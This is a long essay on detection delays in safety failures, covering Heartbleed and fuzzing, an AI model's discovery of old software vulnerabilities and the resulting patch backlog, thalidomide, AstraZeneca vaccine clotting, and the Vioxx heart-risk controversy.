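Two teams found Heartbleed independently in the spring of 2014. Neel Mehta of Google was reading the source code line by line, and engineers at the Finnish security company Codenomicon were improving one of their testing tools. OpenSSL published a fix on 7 April, within a week of Google's report. Detection had taken just over two years. By then about half a million websites were vulnerable, and a thief took some 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. Bloomberg reported that the US National Security Agency had known about the fault for years, which the agency denied. If Bloomberg was right, detection took less time, but the first people to find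 the fault kept it secret.

Heartbleed became the standard objection to a claim the programmer Eric Raymond made about open-source software in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. He wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people look at a program, any fault will be obvious to somebody. OpenSSL's source code had always been public, and a large part of the internet depended on it, but the project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Its millions of users were not reading the code, and each could assume that other people were checking it.

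Raymond denied that Heartbleed refuted him, arguing that critics were comparing an open-source fault they could see with faults in closed software that they couldn't. This is a fair defence of open source against closed source, but it doesn't make his claim any more useful for prediction. Nobody knows whether a program has had enough eyes until a serious fault turns up, and then defenders of the claim can always reply that it hadn't.

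Heartbleed was easy to find once people looked. In February 2014 Apple disclosed a fault in its own encryption code, which drew researchers' attention to similar libraries, and two teams found Heartbleed within weeks. A year later the journalist Hanno Böck showed that two free testing tools that existed before the discovery could find it in about six hours. The profession had the tools to catch this fault but had not used them on one of its most important programs.

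The response to Heartbleed addressed both funding and testing. In April 2014 the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, for which large technology companies pledged more than $3 million over three years. It paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code. In 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, the free testing service that Jia Tan later interfered with, and by 2025 it had helped to find more than 13,000 vulnerabilities. These were real institutional gains, but the money went mainly to projects that people already knew were critical, and ten years after Heartbleed Lasse Collin was still maintaining XZ without pay.

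### Why running a line of code is not testing it

OSS-Fuzz uses fuzzing, or automated random testing. Most modern fuzzers detect crashes and track which parts of the program each input reaches. They keep any input that reaches new code and alter it further.

FFmpeg, a free library that handles video for browsers, phones and streaming services, has had more of this kind of testing than almost any other program. *FFmpeg and a thousand fixes* (Jurczyk and Coldwind, 2014) described two years of continuous fuzzing at Google, which began on some 500 processor cores, grew to 2,000, and led to more than a thousand fixes. Each round typically produced fewer crashes than the one before. FFmpeg may have been running out of bugs, or only of bugs that fuzzing could find.

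At least one serious bug remained undetected until 2026. A 2010 code change had turned a harmless oddity from 2003 into a security flaw. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tools had run the affected line five million times.

A simpler program shows how this can happen. Suppose one line calculates a car's average speed by dividing distance by time. Five million ordinary journeys will all give sensible answers, but the line will fail the first time someone enters a journey of zero seconds. A coverage report, which lists the lines the tests have run, would mark this line as covered after the first journey, and a fuzzer designed to reach new code would be unlikely to keep trying new values there.

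FFmpeg numbered the pieces of each video frame and used one very high number to mean "empty". Real frames contain a handful of pieces, so the count never came near that number. By the rule of three, five million clean runs suggest a failure rate below about one in 1.7 million, but only for inputs like the ones tested. An attacker can deliberately supply an input that would never occur by chance, as often as they want.

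Fuzzing also misses faults that don't cause a crash or some other visible alarm. *Formal verification of floating-point arithmetic at Intel* (Harrison, 2006) gives the example of the Vancouver stock exchange, which started an index at 1,000 in 1982. Its software recalculated the index several thousand times a day and each time cut off everything after the third decimal place. The losses were tiny but always lowered the index, which jumped from 574 to 1,099 when someone finally corrected it. The error never caused a crash, and nobody had been checking the results against an independent calculation, the way Nicely checked the Pentium's.

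### What Claude Mythos Preview found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company withheld it from general release. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple search in which the researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed what might be wrong, and ran the program to check. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy judged whether each report was real and important.

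The oldest fault they describe had been in the networking code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It allowed an outsider to crash the machine. The fault combined two small mistakes, one normally harmless and the other in a part of the program that seemed unreachable. To reach that part, a single number had to be both below one limit and above a higher one. Some numbers that a computer can store meet both conditions, but normal network traffic never produces them, so a careful reviewer could reasonably have dismissed this as impossible.

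About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and found the 27-year-old fault, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the fault cost under $50, but nobody could have known which run that would be. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the 16-year-old fault in FFmpeg critical, and think an attacker would struggle to do more with it than crash the program.

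These prices cover the model's work but not the human work of checking reports and fixing bugs. Outside contractors reviewed 198 of the early reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had passed 6,376 findings from its Claude models to outside security firms, which confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94 percent, as real.

Anthropic pays these firms and sells the models, so this is not quite independent validation. "Real" also includes faults that somebody had already reported and faults too obscure for the maintainers to fix. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact. Even so, a 94 percent confirmation rate is hard to dismiss, and the confirmed list includes well-known programs. One fault on it, rated critical, was found in OpenSSL twelve years after Heartbleed and nearly ten years after OSS-Fuzz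 began.

### The patching backlog

Finding the faults turned out to be the quick part. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for open-source software on 22 May, and they can be set beside those for November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported faults | 281 | 680 |
| Faults reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
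| Faults patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports patched doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the backlog tripled. Over those five months, Anthropic sent between six and seven new reports for every patch maintainers released. Some of the backlog may never need a patch, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check and may include false alarms. Anthropic may also be unaware of some patches.

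The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributed the low count partly to timing, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a fault becomes public and most of that period remained. A rough check against the November figures suggests that timing was not the main problem. Even if all 629 patches had fixed faults reported by 22 May, about 60 percent of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

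The company's other explanation, that maintainers were overloaded, fits better, since some had asked it to slow down. Progress has been much faster where an organisation's paid staff repair its own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Help with repairs matters too. FFmpeg's developers publicly thanked Anthropic for sending working patches (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Anthropic has also given $4 million to open-source security organisations, which is more than companies first pledged after Heartbleed, but there are many more faults to fix.

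Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the low number of patches. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that the company was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic withholds them because publishing an unpatched fault would help attackers. As a partial safeguard, it publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later check individual claims and confirm that it did not change the details. For now, they can't judge how serious most of the backlog is.

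### Did the culture fail, or did it get a new tool?

Heartbleed was mostly a failure of safety culture. Adequate tools existed and OpenSSL was obviously important, but almost nobody was paying to have it examined. The Pentium flaw was a milder failure of the same kind, since a few hours of dividing random numbers and checking the results against another machine would probably have exposed it.

The faults in OpenBSD and FFmpeg are harder to blame on neglect. Google had spent two years fuzzing FFmpeg at enormous scale, and OpenBSD's developers are known for auditing their code. People had applied the best methods they had, but those methods missed certain kinds of fault.

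But everything the new tool found was within human understanding. An experienced programmer can follow the explanation of the OpenBSD fault in a few minutes. The profession had lacked the patience to read every file again and again, on the assumption that something was wrong with it. Mythos Preview did this for about $20 a run, a price at which no company could have hired experts to do it, so it became affordable to look for faults that few people would previously have thought worth the effort.

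This is good news for the optimists, with two reservations. The discoveries came 16 and 27 years after the faults were introduced, and someone else could have found them earlier and kept quiet. Easier searching is also just as useful to attackers, who need only one unpatched fault and don't have to wait for a maintainer. Detecting many old mistakes may now take days instead of decades, but for projects run by volunteers, the delay between finding a fault and acting on it has become the larger danger.

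## Thalidomide: a rare and distinctive harm

Programmers can recheck old code when better tools appear, but a medicine is harder to recheck because some of its effects show up only in patients, long after the dose. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide as a sedative in November 1957. The drug did the most damage to children whose mothers took it early in pregnancy, so the harm became visible at birth, about eight months after the dose.

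Grünenthal sold thalidomide without a prescription under the name Contergan. *Life situation of women impaired by Thalidomide embryopathy in North Rhine-Westphalia* records that advertisements in other countries called it "free from untoward side effects" and gave the impression that pregnant women could use it safely. In four years the drug injured some 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*, and many more died in the womb.

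### What the tests left out

Grünenthal based its claim that thalidomide was safe mainly on mice that survived doses of more than 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. An older sedative killed half the mice given it at 300 milligrams per kilogram. But *The History of Thalidomide* points out that the researchers never measured how much thalidomide reached the animals' blood. The drug barely dissolves in water, and the mice were absorbing very little of it. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at the British distributor, Distillers, raised the possibility of poor absorption in print. He later found that finely ground thalidomide in sugar solution, similar to a preparation Grünenthal had just begun selling for children, was highly toxic to mice.

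Nobody tested thalidomide on pregnant animals before people started taking it. Testing standards were low at the time, but some researchers exceeded them. In 1954 the developer of another sedative, meprobamate, mated treated rats and examined their young.

A similar test might not have revealed thalidomide's danger. Somers produced limb deformities in rabbits within five months of the drug's withdrawal, but rat embryos more often died and were reabsorbed. Some laboratories found no effect, probably because the drug had broken down in solution before the animals received it.

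### Nerve damage and a denial

The first warnings concerned adults. From April 1959, doctors and pharmacists told Grünenthal's representatives about patients with cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness. A neurologist, R. Voss, found nerve damage in three people who had taken thalidomide for a year, and in October he asked the company whether the drug could harm nerves. Grünenthal replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice".

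Voss described the three cases at a congress in April 1960, and other doctors reported cases too. One of them, a neurologist named Frenkel, wrote a paper on 20 patients, and Grünenthal's representatives tried to persuade him to withdraw or delay it. By the end of May 1961 doctors had linked at least 1,300 cases of nerve damage to the drug, and Grünenthal had to move towards selling it only on prescription.

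Spontaneous reporting therefore began before anyone had organised it. But the reports went to the manufacturer, which had a commercial reason to play them down and no obligation to show them to anyone else.

### The search for a cause

Most of the affected children had phocomelia, in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing, so that a hand or foot grows close to the trunk. In 1959 a Munich gynaecologist, Weidenbach, described a baby with phocomelia of all four limbs. He found no similar case in the German literature, or in the records that a Bavarian institution for disabled children had kept since 1913. In September 1960 two doctors, Kosenow and Pfeiffer, told a paediatric meeting about two severely malformed children born on consecutive days in the same small town.

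By early 1961 the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz was sure that the malformations had a single cause. He asked one affected family about new drugs and received a list of ten that did not include Contergan. Other mothers had taken thalidomide without knowing, because some combination remedies contained it but did not name it.

A colleague, Weicker, came close to identifying the cause in August 1961. He had collected 20 cases, and Contergan appeared in five of them. He wrote to hospitals in the United States to ask whether they had seen the same malformations, and only one centre had. Weicker wrongly believed that Americans were buying the drug too, so he ruled it out. In an oral history for the American drug regulator, the FDA, the medical officer Frances Kelsey said that letters from the German company had given that impression. Had Weicker known that the drug was not on sale there, he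 could have treated the near absence of American cases as strong evidence that thalidomide was to blame. The one centre with cases was in Cincinnati, the home of Merrell, the company that was distributing thalidomide to American doctors for trials.

The Sydney obstetrician William McBride was the first to suspect thalidomide. He delivered a baby with phocomelia on 4 May 1961, and two more babies with the condition were born at his hospital by 8 June. McBride had never seen it there before, although the hospital delivered 4,000 babies a year. (Some accounts credit a midwife, Pat Sparrow, with noticing the pattern.) The case notes showed that thalidomide was the only drug the three mothers had taken, and the hospital stopped using it on 13 June. McBride asked a professor of pharmacology to test the drug on animals, but the professor thought the evidence too weak to justify the expense. McBride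 also told Distillers' Australian representatives of his suspicion, and their report reached London on 21 November.

By then Lenz had visited two more families and found that both mothers had taken Contergan. Weicker went back through his records and found 34 such cases. Lenz telephoned Grünenthal, which told him to expect a visit in a few days. He decided this was too slow and sent a registered letter on 16 November. Grünenthal withdrew the drug on 27 November and Distillers followed on 2 December, according to *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (Metters and colleagues, 2004).

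Detection took about 43 months from the German launch to McBride's discovery, and 48 to Lenz's. Action came 11 days after Lenz's letter but more than five months after McBride's hospital acted, and pregnant women in many countries kept taking the drug during those months. The discovery did not depend on one unusual person, since two doctors on different continents found the cause independently and Weicker nearly did. It came late in large part because there was nowhere to bring the evidence together.

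### Why a handful of cases was enough

Wiedemann, a paediatrician in Krefeld, had seen four of these limb malformations at his clinic between 1950 and 1959. He then saw 13 in ten months. Four cases in 120 months is a rate of one every 30 months, so the number to expect in ten months was

$$\frac{4}{120} \times 10 \approx 0.33$$

Wiedemann saw 13 cases in ten months, 39 times as many as expected at the old rate. If cases arise independently at that rate, a clinic has about a 1 in 200 chance of seeing three or more in ten months, and less than a one in a thousand trillion chance of seeing 13.

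Three cases in one clinic are weaker evidence than the 1 in 200 chance suggests, because a country with several hundred clinics should expect one or two to have such a run by luck, and the doctors there are the ones who will write to a journal. Thirteen cases in one clinic are far too many to be luck, but they show only that something has changed. To connect the change with a drug, someone has to compare people who took it with people who didn't. McBride did this in a letter to *The Lancet* that December, reporting severe abnormalities in almost 20 percent of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, compared with about 1.5 percent of babies normally.

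The rarity of phocomelia mattered more to detecting the harm than the number of children affected. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, found the new malformations in 0.17 percent of Hamburg's newborns, while other malformations had not increased. At a hospital the size of McBride's, that would be about seven babies a year, compared with about 60 normally born there each year with some congenital abnormality. That figure varies by about eight from year to year through chance alone, so seven extra cases of a familiar defect would probably have gone unnoticed.

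Some experts hesitated to blame thalidomide even though the defect was so distinctive. In April 1962 Josef Warkany, a leading authority on the causes of birth defects, still had doubts, because some women had taken the drug and had healthy babies. Researchers later found that the drug causes these defects only if taken during a period of about two weeks in early pregnancy. Warkany thought the real proof was that the epidemic ended after the drug left the market.

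### Kelsey asks for evidence

The United States escaped most of the harm because the FDA never approved thalidomide, although nobody at the agency had linked it to birth defects. Merrell applied in September 1960. The FDA gave the application to Kelsey, who had joined a month earlier, because her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be easy to review. If the agency didn't object within 60 days, the company could legally start selling the drug.

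All three reviewers of the application found problems. The chemist, who read German, caught mistakes in the translated studies. The pharmacologist asked how much of the drug the animals had absorbed, the same question Somers had raised. Kelsey, who handled the human studies, considered the 30 or so doctors' reports closer to testimonials than to science. Merrell sent more material, which the reviewers also found inadequate. The company was impatient because it had hoped to launch before Christmas, when sedatives sold best.

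Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, about four patients with nerve symptoms after long use of thalidomide. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had also seen it but had not told her. The FDA had recently become concerned about drugs that harmed newborn babies, and Kelsey reasoned that a drug that injured adult nerves after a few months might injure a fetus exposed for up to nine. Merrell's studies of pregnant women covered only late pregnancy. Murray assured her that with so many people taking the drug, any problem would already have been noticed.

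When Murray telephoned on 30 November 1961 with the news from Germany, Kelsey was, in her own words, "very surprised". She had been objecting to a lack of evidence and had not been thinking of missing limbs in particular. Independent validation can stop a failure that the reviewers haven't identified, as it did here, because the company had to show that the drug was safe and the people judging its evidence gained nothing by approving it.

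The FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, an official biography, credits her with saving perhaps thousands of people from death or lifelong disability. Kelsey called it a team effort, and all three reviewers did object. There was also some luck in the timing. Merrell had agreed to print a warning that the drug's safety in pregnancy was unknown, and the FDA might have settled for that if European doctors had needed another year to find the cause of the birth defects.

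The law also left a large gap in protection because it controlled drug sales but barely controlled trials. Merrell had supplied thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors and told some of them not to bother much about records. The FDA did not learn the scale of this distribution until April 1962. It traced 17 affected births in the United States, about half of them from drugs obtained abroad, and Kelsey did not believe the list was complete.

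### From suspicion to signal

Congress had been arguing over drug law for five or six years when newspapers reported how widely Merrell had distributed thalidomide. It then passed the 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously. The amendments and the regulations that followed required companies to submit safety evidence before testing a drug on people, and to tell the FDA at once about alarming side effects. Doctors had to get patients' consent, and companies now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe.

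Britain gave doctors an official body to report to, which McBride had lacked. On 4 May 1964 Derrick Dunlop, chairman of the new Committee on Safety of Drugs, wrote to every doctor in the country asking them to report promptly any reaction they suspected a drug had caused. The reply cards were yellow, so the system became known as the Yellow Card scheme. Dunlop promised confidentiality, and health ministers promised never to use the reports to discipline doctors or question their prescribing costs. Within a year doctors were sending up to 100 cards a week.

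A report becomes useful in combination with others. The regulator's staff ask the doctor for missing details, look for similar reports, and judge whether there are more than chance would produce. If so, they have a signal, meaning information that points to a possible link between a drug and a reaction that was previously unknown or poorly documented. A signal is a reason to investigate and doesn't establish the cause. (Even a celebrated observer can be unreliable. An Australian tribunal later found that McBride had falsified data in research on another suspected cause of birth defects.)

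Often nobody knows how many people have taken a drug, so staff cannot calculate an expected number of cases. They can instead check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of that drug's reports, compared with its share for other drugs. *Birth defects reporting and the use of dydrogesterone* applied this method to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, which then held about 29 million reports from 150 countries. The WHO programme behind it began in 1968 with ten members, according to *WHODrug*, and now has more than 170. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* describes the programme's purpose as alerting countries to patterns that their own data might not reveal.

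Most doctors don't report drug reactions, which weakens pooling. *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals* gives an estimate that only 10 percent of serious reactions in Britain reach the regulator. At that rate, Wiedemann's 13 cases would have produced one report, or perhaps two. A hundred clinics like his would have produced about 130, still four times the 33 cases expected from all causes. Pooling can make up for a lot of underreporting when a harm is rare and the increase is large, but it helps much less when a drug slightly raises the rate of a common illness.

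The scheme has had successes. Metters and colleagues list hazards it helped to identify between 1995 and 2003, including kidney failure from a plant used in Chinese herbal remedies, which Britain then banned. They also note that a new medicine may have been tested on as few as 1,500 patients. By the rule of three, even if none of those patients had a serious reaction, the true rate could still be one in 500.

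### The AstraZeneca vaccine in 2021

Britain began giving AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine to the public on 4 January 2021. *Risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome after COVID‐19 vaccination* notes that early trials had found no major adverse effects. But a few recipients developed blood clots in unusual places together with a shortage of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. Based on Yellow Card reports, the rate was later estimated at 15.1 per million first or unknown doses, or about one in 66,000. A trial would have needed some 200,000 vaccinated people for a 95 percent chance of including at least one case, and a single case would have been only weak evidence that the vaccine was the cause.

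The first public sign came on 7 March, when Austria announced that it had suspended one batch of the vaccine after cases of clotting. By 10 March the European Medicines Agency had received 30 reports of clots among more than five million recipients. At face value, this was reassuring. Roughly one adult in a thousand gets a clot in a vein each year, so among five million unvaccinated people, about 190 would get one in any two weeks.

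The pattern became clear when doctors looked at clots with low platelets separately from ordinary clots. *To what extent AstraZeneca ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 vaccine is safe and effective?* reports that a Norwegian team found five patients with this combination within ten days of vaccination, among just over 130,000 vaccinated people. Even if the combination normally affected one person in 100,000 each year, which is a generous assumption, a group that size would have only about 0.04 cases in ten days.

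Norwegian, German and British clinical teams, led by Nina Schultz, Andreas Greinacher and Marie Scully, described the disorder in papers published that April. It resembled a rare reaction involving antibodies to platelet factor 4, a protein that platelets release. *Vaccine-Induced Immune Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia* reports that investigators tested patients for the same antibodies because of this resemblance, and found them. *Association of cerebral venous thrombosis with recent COVID-19 vaccination* reports that on 7 April British regulators concluded that there was "a possible link" and issued new guidance.

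Detection took about nine weeks from the start of British vaccination to the first official alarm, and 13 to the regulators' conclusion. Doctors and institutions both deserve credit. Regulators were already collecting reports when the clinical teams explained them, but the total number of clots could have kept looking normal for some time if nobody had recognised the odd combination.

Thirteen weeks is a great improvement on 43 months, but the vaccine was an easier case. Its harm usually appeared within a month, in the person who had received the dose, while millions of people were getting the same product and doctors were watching for side effects. *The History of Thalidomide* reports that the first child affected by thalidomide was born in December 1956, almost a year before the launch, to a woman whose husband worked for Grünenthal and had been given sample tablets for her. Even counting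 only from the summer of 1958, when the first children exposed after the launch were due, it took about three years for anyone to find the cause.

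## Vioxx: more of a common illness

McBride suspected thalidomide after only three births because phocomelia was so rare. Doctors had no such clue with Vioxx, the brand name of the painkiller rofecoxib, which the American company Merck began selling in May 1999. The drug caused heart attacks, and many people who took it for arthritis were already at an age when heart attacks are common.

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-2, which promotes pain and inflammation, and COX-1, which helps protect the stomach. People who take these drugs for years can therefore develop ulcers and bleeding. Rofecoxib (Vioxx) acted almost entirely on COX-2, so it was expected to relieve pain equally well with less harm to the stomach. About 80 million people had taken it by the time Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004.

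### What one doctor can see

Suppose 100 of a doctor's patients take a new painkiller for a year, and one in 100 such patients would normally have a heart attack in that time. The doctor should expect one heart attack if the drug is harmless and two if it doubles the risk. Chance will move the actual number up or down. When the expected number is *m*, the probability of seeing exactly *k* is roughly

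$$P(k) = \frac{m^k e^{-m}}{k!}$$

With a harmless drug, 26 percent of doctors would see two or more heart attacks in the year, and with the harmful one, 41 percent would see one or none. A doctor who sees exactly two learns very little, because that result is only about 1.5 times as likely with the harmful drug as with the harmless one. Each heart attack will also have an obvious explanation, such as the patient's age or smoking, so the doctor has little reason to suspect the drug and report it.

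Among a million patients, the expected number is 10,000, and the actual number typically varies by about 100 either way by chance. A drug that doubled the risk would add another 10,000, which is a hundred times the usual random variation. But nobody treats a million patients, so someone has to gather their records and know that 10,000 was the number to expect. The only good way to find that number is to look at similar people who didn't take the drug. People with arthritis tend to be older than the rest of the population, so the national average isn't a fair comparison.

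### Twenty heart attacks against four

The first good comparison came from VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research), a trial Merck ran to show that rofecoxib was safer for the gut than naproxen. It included 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis at 301 centres in 22 countries, according to HealthDay's *New England Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study Data*. Half took 50 milligrams of rofecoxib a day and half took naproxen, for an average of eight months. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, rofecoxib cut serious gut damage by about half.

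Patients taking rofecoxib also had five times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen, 20 against 4. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the difference could mean that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. The paper presented it only as a benefit of naproxen and did not discuss the possibility that rofecoxib was doing harm. The naproxen explanation had some biological support, because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood platelets less likely to clump together. But researchers had also known since the 1990s that rofecoxib reduced the body's production of prostacyclin, a substance that widens blood vessels and discourages clotting.

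Simple arithmetic counts against the naproxen theory. The two groups were almost the same size, so if rofecoxib had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented 16 heart attacks out of 20, or 80 percent. Aspirin had prevented 44 percent of first heart attacks in a famous trial of American male doctors, and nobody had shown naproxen to be better than aspirin. When researchers later pooled 11 observational studies, they put naproxen's protection at about 14 percent. At that rate, the naproxen group would have had

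$$\frac{4}{0.86} \approx 4.7$$

heart attacks without the drug. Protection by naproxen would then explain less than one of the 16 extra cases.

Readers of the paper could not do quite this sum, because its percentages were based on 17 heart attacks among the rofecoxib patients instead of 20. In December 2005 the journal's editors wrote in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that they had assumed the other three came too late for the authors to include. But a memo that emerged in a lawsuit showed that at least two of the authors had known about them by 5 July 2000, more than four months before publication. Someone had also deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before it was first submitted.

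Adding the three cases raises the relative risk (the rate in one group divided by the rate in the other) only from 4.25 to 5. They mattered more to the paper's reassuring claim that the extra heart attacks were confined to patients who should have been taking aspirin for their hearts. Among everyone else, the published data had 9 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on the comparison drug, while the full data had 12 and 4. Curfman and colleagues called the paper's conclusion misleading.

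Merck answered that the three heart attacks had happened after a cut-off date set before the analysis. The editors later objected that the cut-off for heart problems fell a month earlier than the one for gut problems. But Merck had sent all 20 cases to the FDA in August 2000, before the paper came out, and the agency posted the full count online the following February. Doctors who relied on the journal did not have the correct number.

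### The answer from a polyp trial

An FDA advisory committee discussed VIGOR in February 2001. Topol (2004), in *Failing the Public Health*, says the agency's only significant action after that was to tell Merck, on 11 April 2002, to add precautions about heart risks to the package insert. Topol, a cardiologist, was among the first to question the drug in print, in August 2001.

Merck meanwhile kept promoting Vioxx, and sales reached $2.5 billion in 2003. Berman (2021) examined internal emails to find out what Merck's scientists knew about the heart risk in the year from August 2000, when the marketing was especially aggressive. In one email, a senior researcher called the risk "clearly there". Merck prepared its sales representatives for awkward questions with a document titled "Dodge Ball Vioxx".

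APPROVe, a trial Merck had set up to test whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps, finally settled the question. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported the heart results for the trial's 2,586 patients, who took either a placebo or 25 milligrams of rofecoxib a day, half the dose in VIGOR. According to *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, 46 patients on rofecoxib had clot-related events, mostly heart attacks and strokes, against 26 on placebo. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, gives the three-year rates as 3.6 percent and 2.0 percent. Since a placebo can't protect the heart, the naproxen theory could not explain the difference. Merck withdrew the drug within days of the trial's safety board recommending a halt.

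Merck said at the time that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of use. This claim mattered to the millions of people who had taken Vioxx for a few weeks or months, and to the lawsuits some of them were filing, but the evidence for it was weak. In 2006 the investigators found an error in their statistics and corrected the paper, removing the statement that the risk increased after 18 months.

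### How early could anyone have known?

Within weeks of the withdrawal, a team led by Peter Jüni at the University of Berne published a cumulative meta-analysis. A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials, and in a cumulative one, researchers add the trials one at a time, in the order the results became available, to see when the answer became clear.

Before Jüni's team added the VIGOR trial, the running total was 5,193 patients and 16 heart attacks, with no sign of an increased risk. By the end of 2000, it was 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks, and the relative risk was 2.30 (95 percent confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). Another year of trials barely changed the estimate. The team concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

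Merck's reply, that naproxen protected the heart, was reasonable. VIGOR supplied 24 of the 64 heart attacks in the final total, and the increase was concentrated in trials that compared Vioxx with naproxen, where the relative risk was 2.93. In trials against a placebo it was 1.04, or almost no increase, as one would expect if Merck was right. Jüni's team answered that so few patients had heart attacks in the placebo trials that chance could easily explain the gap, and the confidence interval for those trials was wide, from 0.34 to 3.12. The placebo trials therefore couldn't establish whether the drug was safe or dangerous.

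A later analysis avoided the problem by using only Merck's placebo-controlled trials, including some in other diseases, and by counting deaths and all clot-related events. HealthDay's *Rofecoxib Cardiovascular Risk Apparent in Late 2000* reports that the risk on rofecoxib was 2.18 times the risk on placebo in the trials completed by December 2000. The ratio was 1.35 with data up to June 2001, 1.39 by April 2002 and 1.43 by September 2004. The first estimate was clearly imprecise, since it fell so far in six months, but the estimates changed little from mid-2001 onward.

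In hindsight, both analyses look more decisive than they would have at the time. Checking a drug for dozens of possible harms after every trial will sometimes produce a worrying result by chance. But after VIGOR, a large difference in a randomised trial and a plausible mechanism gave specific reason to suspect heart attacks. Merck could easily have looked further, because it had sponsored every trial in Jüni's analysis and already held the data. By the end of 2000, the evidence seems strong enough to have justified a prominent warning and an urgent study, if not a withdrawal.

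Jüni's team also noticed that the trials had mostly recruited people with healthy hearts. The comparison groups had about 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 people a year. Among middle-aged and elderly people in Tennessee on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes), the rate was 11.6, and more than 40 percent of those who took rofecoxib had a history of heart disease. At the same relative risk of 2.24, the drug would cause one extra heart attack a year for every 556 people like those in the trials, but one for every 70 people like those in Tennessee. Even if testers had measured the relative risk perfectly, they would have underestimated the harm to the Tennessee patients by a factor of eight if they had looked only at people with healthy hearts.

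### David Graham and the health-plan records

While Merck waited for trials, the FDA was paying for a search of patients' records. David Graham, a scientist in its Office of Drug Safety, worked with Kaiser Permanente, a health plan with more than six million members in California. His team started with 1.4 million people who had taken anti-inflammatory drugs between 1999 and 2001. They found 8,143 who had suffered a heart attack or sudden cardiac death and compared each with up to four people of the same age and sex who had not.

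Patients taking rofecoxib had 1.59 times the risk of heart problems of patients taking celecoxib, a rival COX-2 drug. At doses above 25 milligrams, they had 3.58 times the risk. These figures have wide margins of error because, although the study was large, only 68 of the patients with heart problems were taking rofecoxib at the time, ten of them at the high dose. Naproxen did not appear to protect against heart problems.

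The published study put the number of extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States at between 88,000 and 140,000. HealthDay's *Study Blames Vioxx for Up to 140,000 Cases of Heart Disease* (2005) reports that up to 40 percent of them may have been fatal. Nobody counted these cases one by one. An estimate of this kind comes from

$$\text{extra cases} = N \times r \times (RR - 1)$$

where *N* is the number of years that patients spent on the drug, *r* is their normal rate of heart disease and *RR* is the relative risk. The answer is very sensitive to the last term. Graham's relative risk was 1.59 when he compared rofecoxib with celecoxib, but 1.34 when he compared it with having stopped anti-inflammatory drugs at least two months earlier. Using 1.34 instead of 1.59 would reduce the number of extra cases by about 42 percent. The true toll was probably in the tens of thousands, but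 it's hard to be more exact than that.

Graham's superiors at the FDA disputed his conclusions. He had presented early results at a conference in France in August 2004, a month before the withdrawal, according to FDAnews' *Up To 140,000 Serious Vioxx Cases Found by Controversial Graham Study*. On 18 November he told the Senate Finance Committee that managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions, and that the agency could not protect the country from another Vioxx. He objected that the office that approved a drug also decided how to respond when problems appeared, which gave it a reason to defend the approval. The FDA replied that Graham had changed his conclusions voluntarily after colleagues commented on them, as scientists normally do.

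The managers had some reason for caution. Pink Sheet's *FDA/Kaiser Study Revises Cardiovascular Risk For Merck's Vioxx* reports that Graham's team later revised the data because it had misapplied the study's entry criteria. After the revision, the comparison with former users was barely compatible with no effect. The comparison with celecoxib still showed harm, though, and by then APPROVe had confirmed it. Graham's structural complaint is more persuasive than his numbers, because people who judge their own past approvals cannot validate them independently.

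### Detection was quick and action was slow

Merck had VIGOR's main results in March 2000, ten months after it launched Vioxx. If that counts as detection, the profession did much better than it had with thalidomide, which took 43 months, even though the problem was harder. A stricter standard would count detection only from the point when someone had good reason to reject the naproxen theory. Anyone who pooled the trials could have had that reason by the end of 2000, about 19 months after launch.

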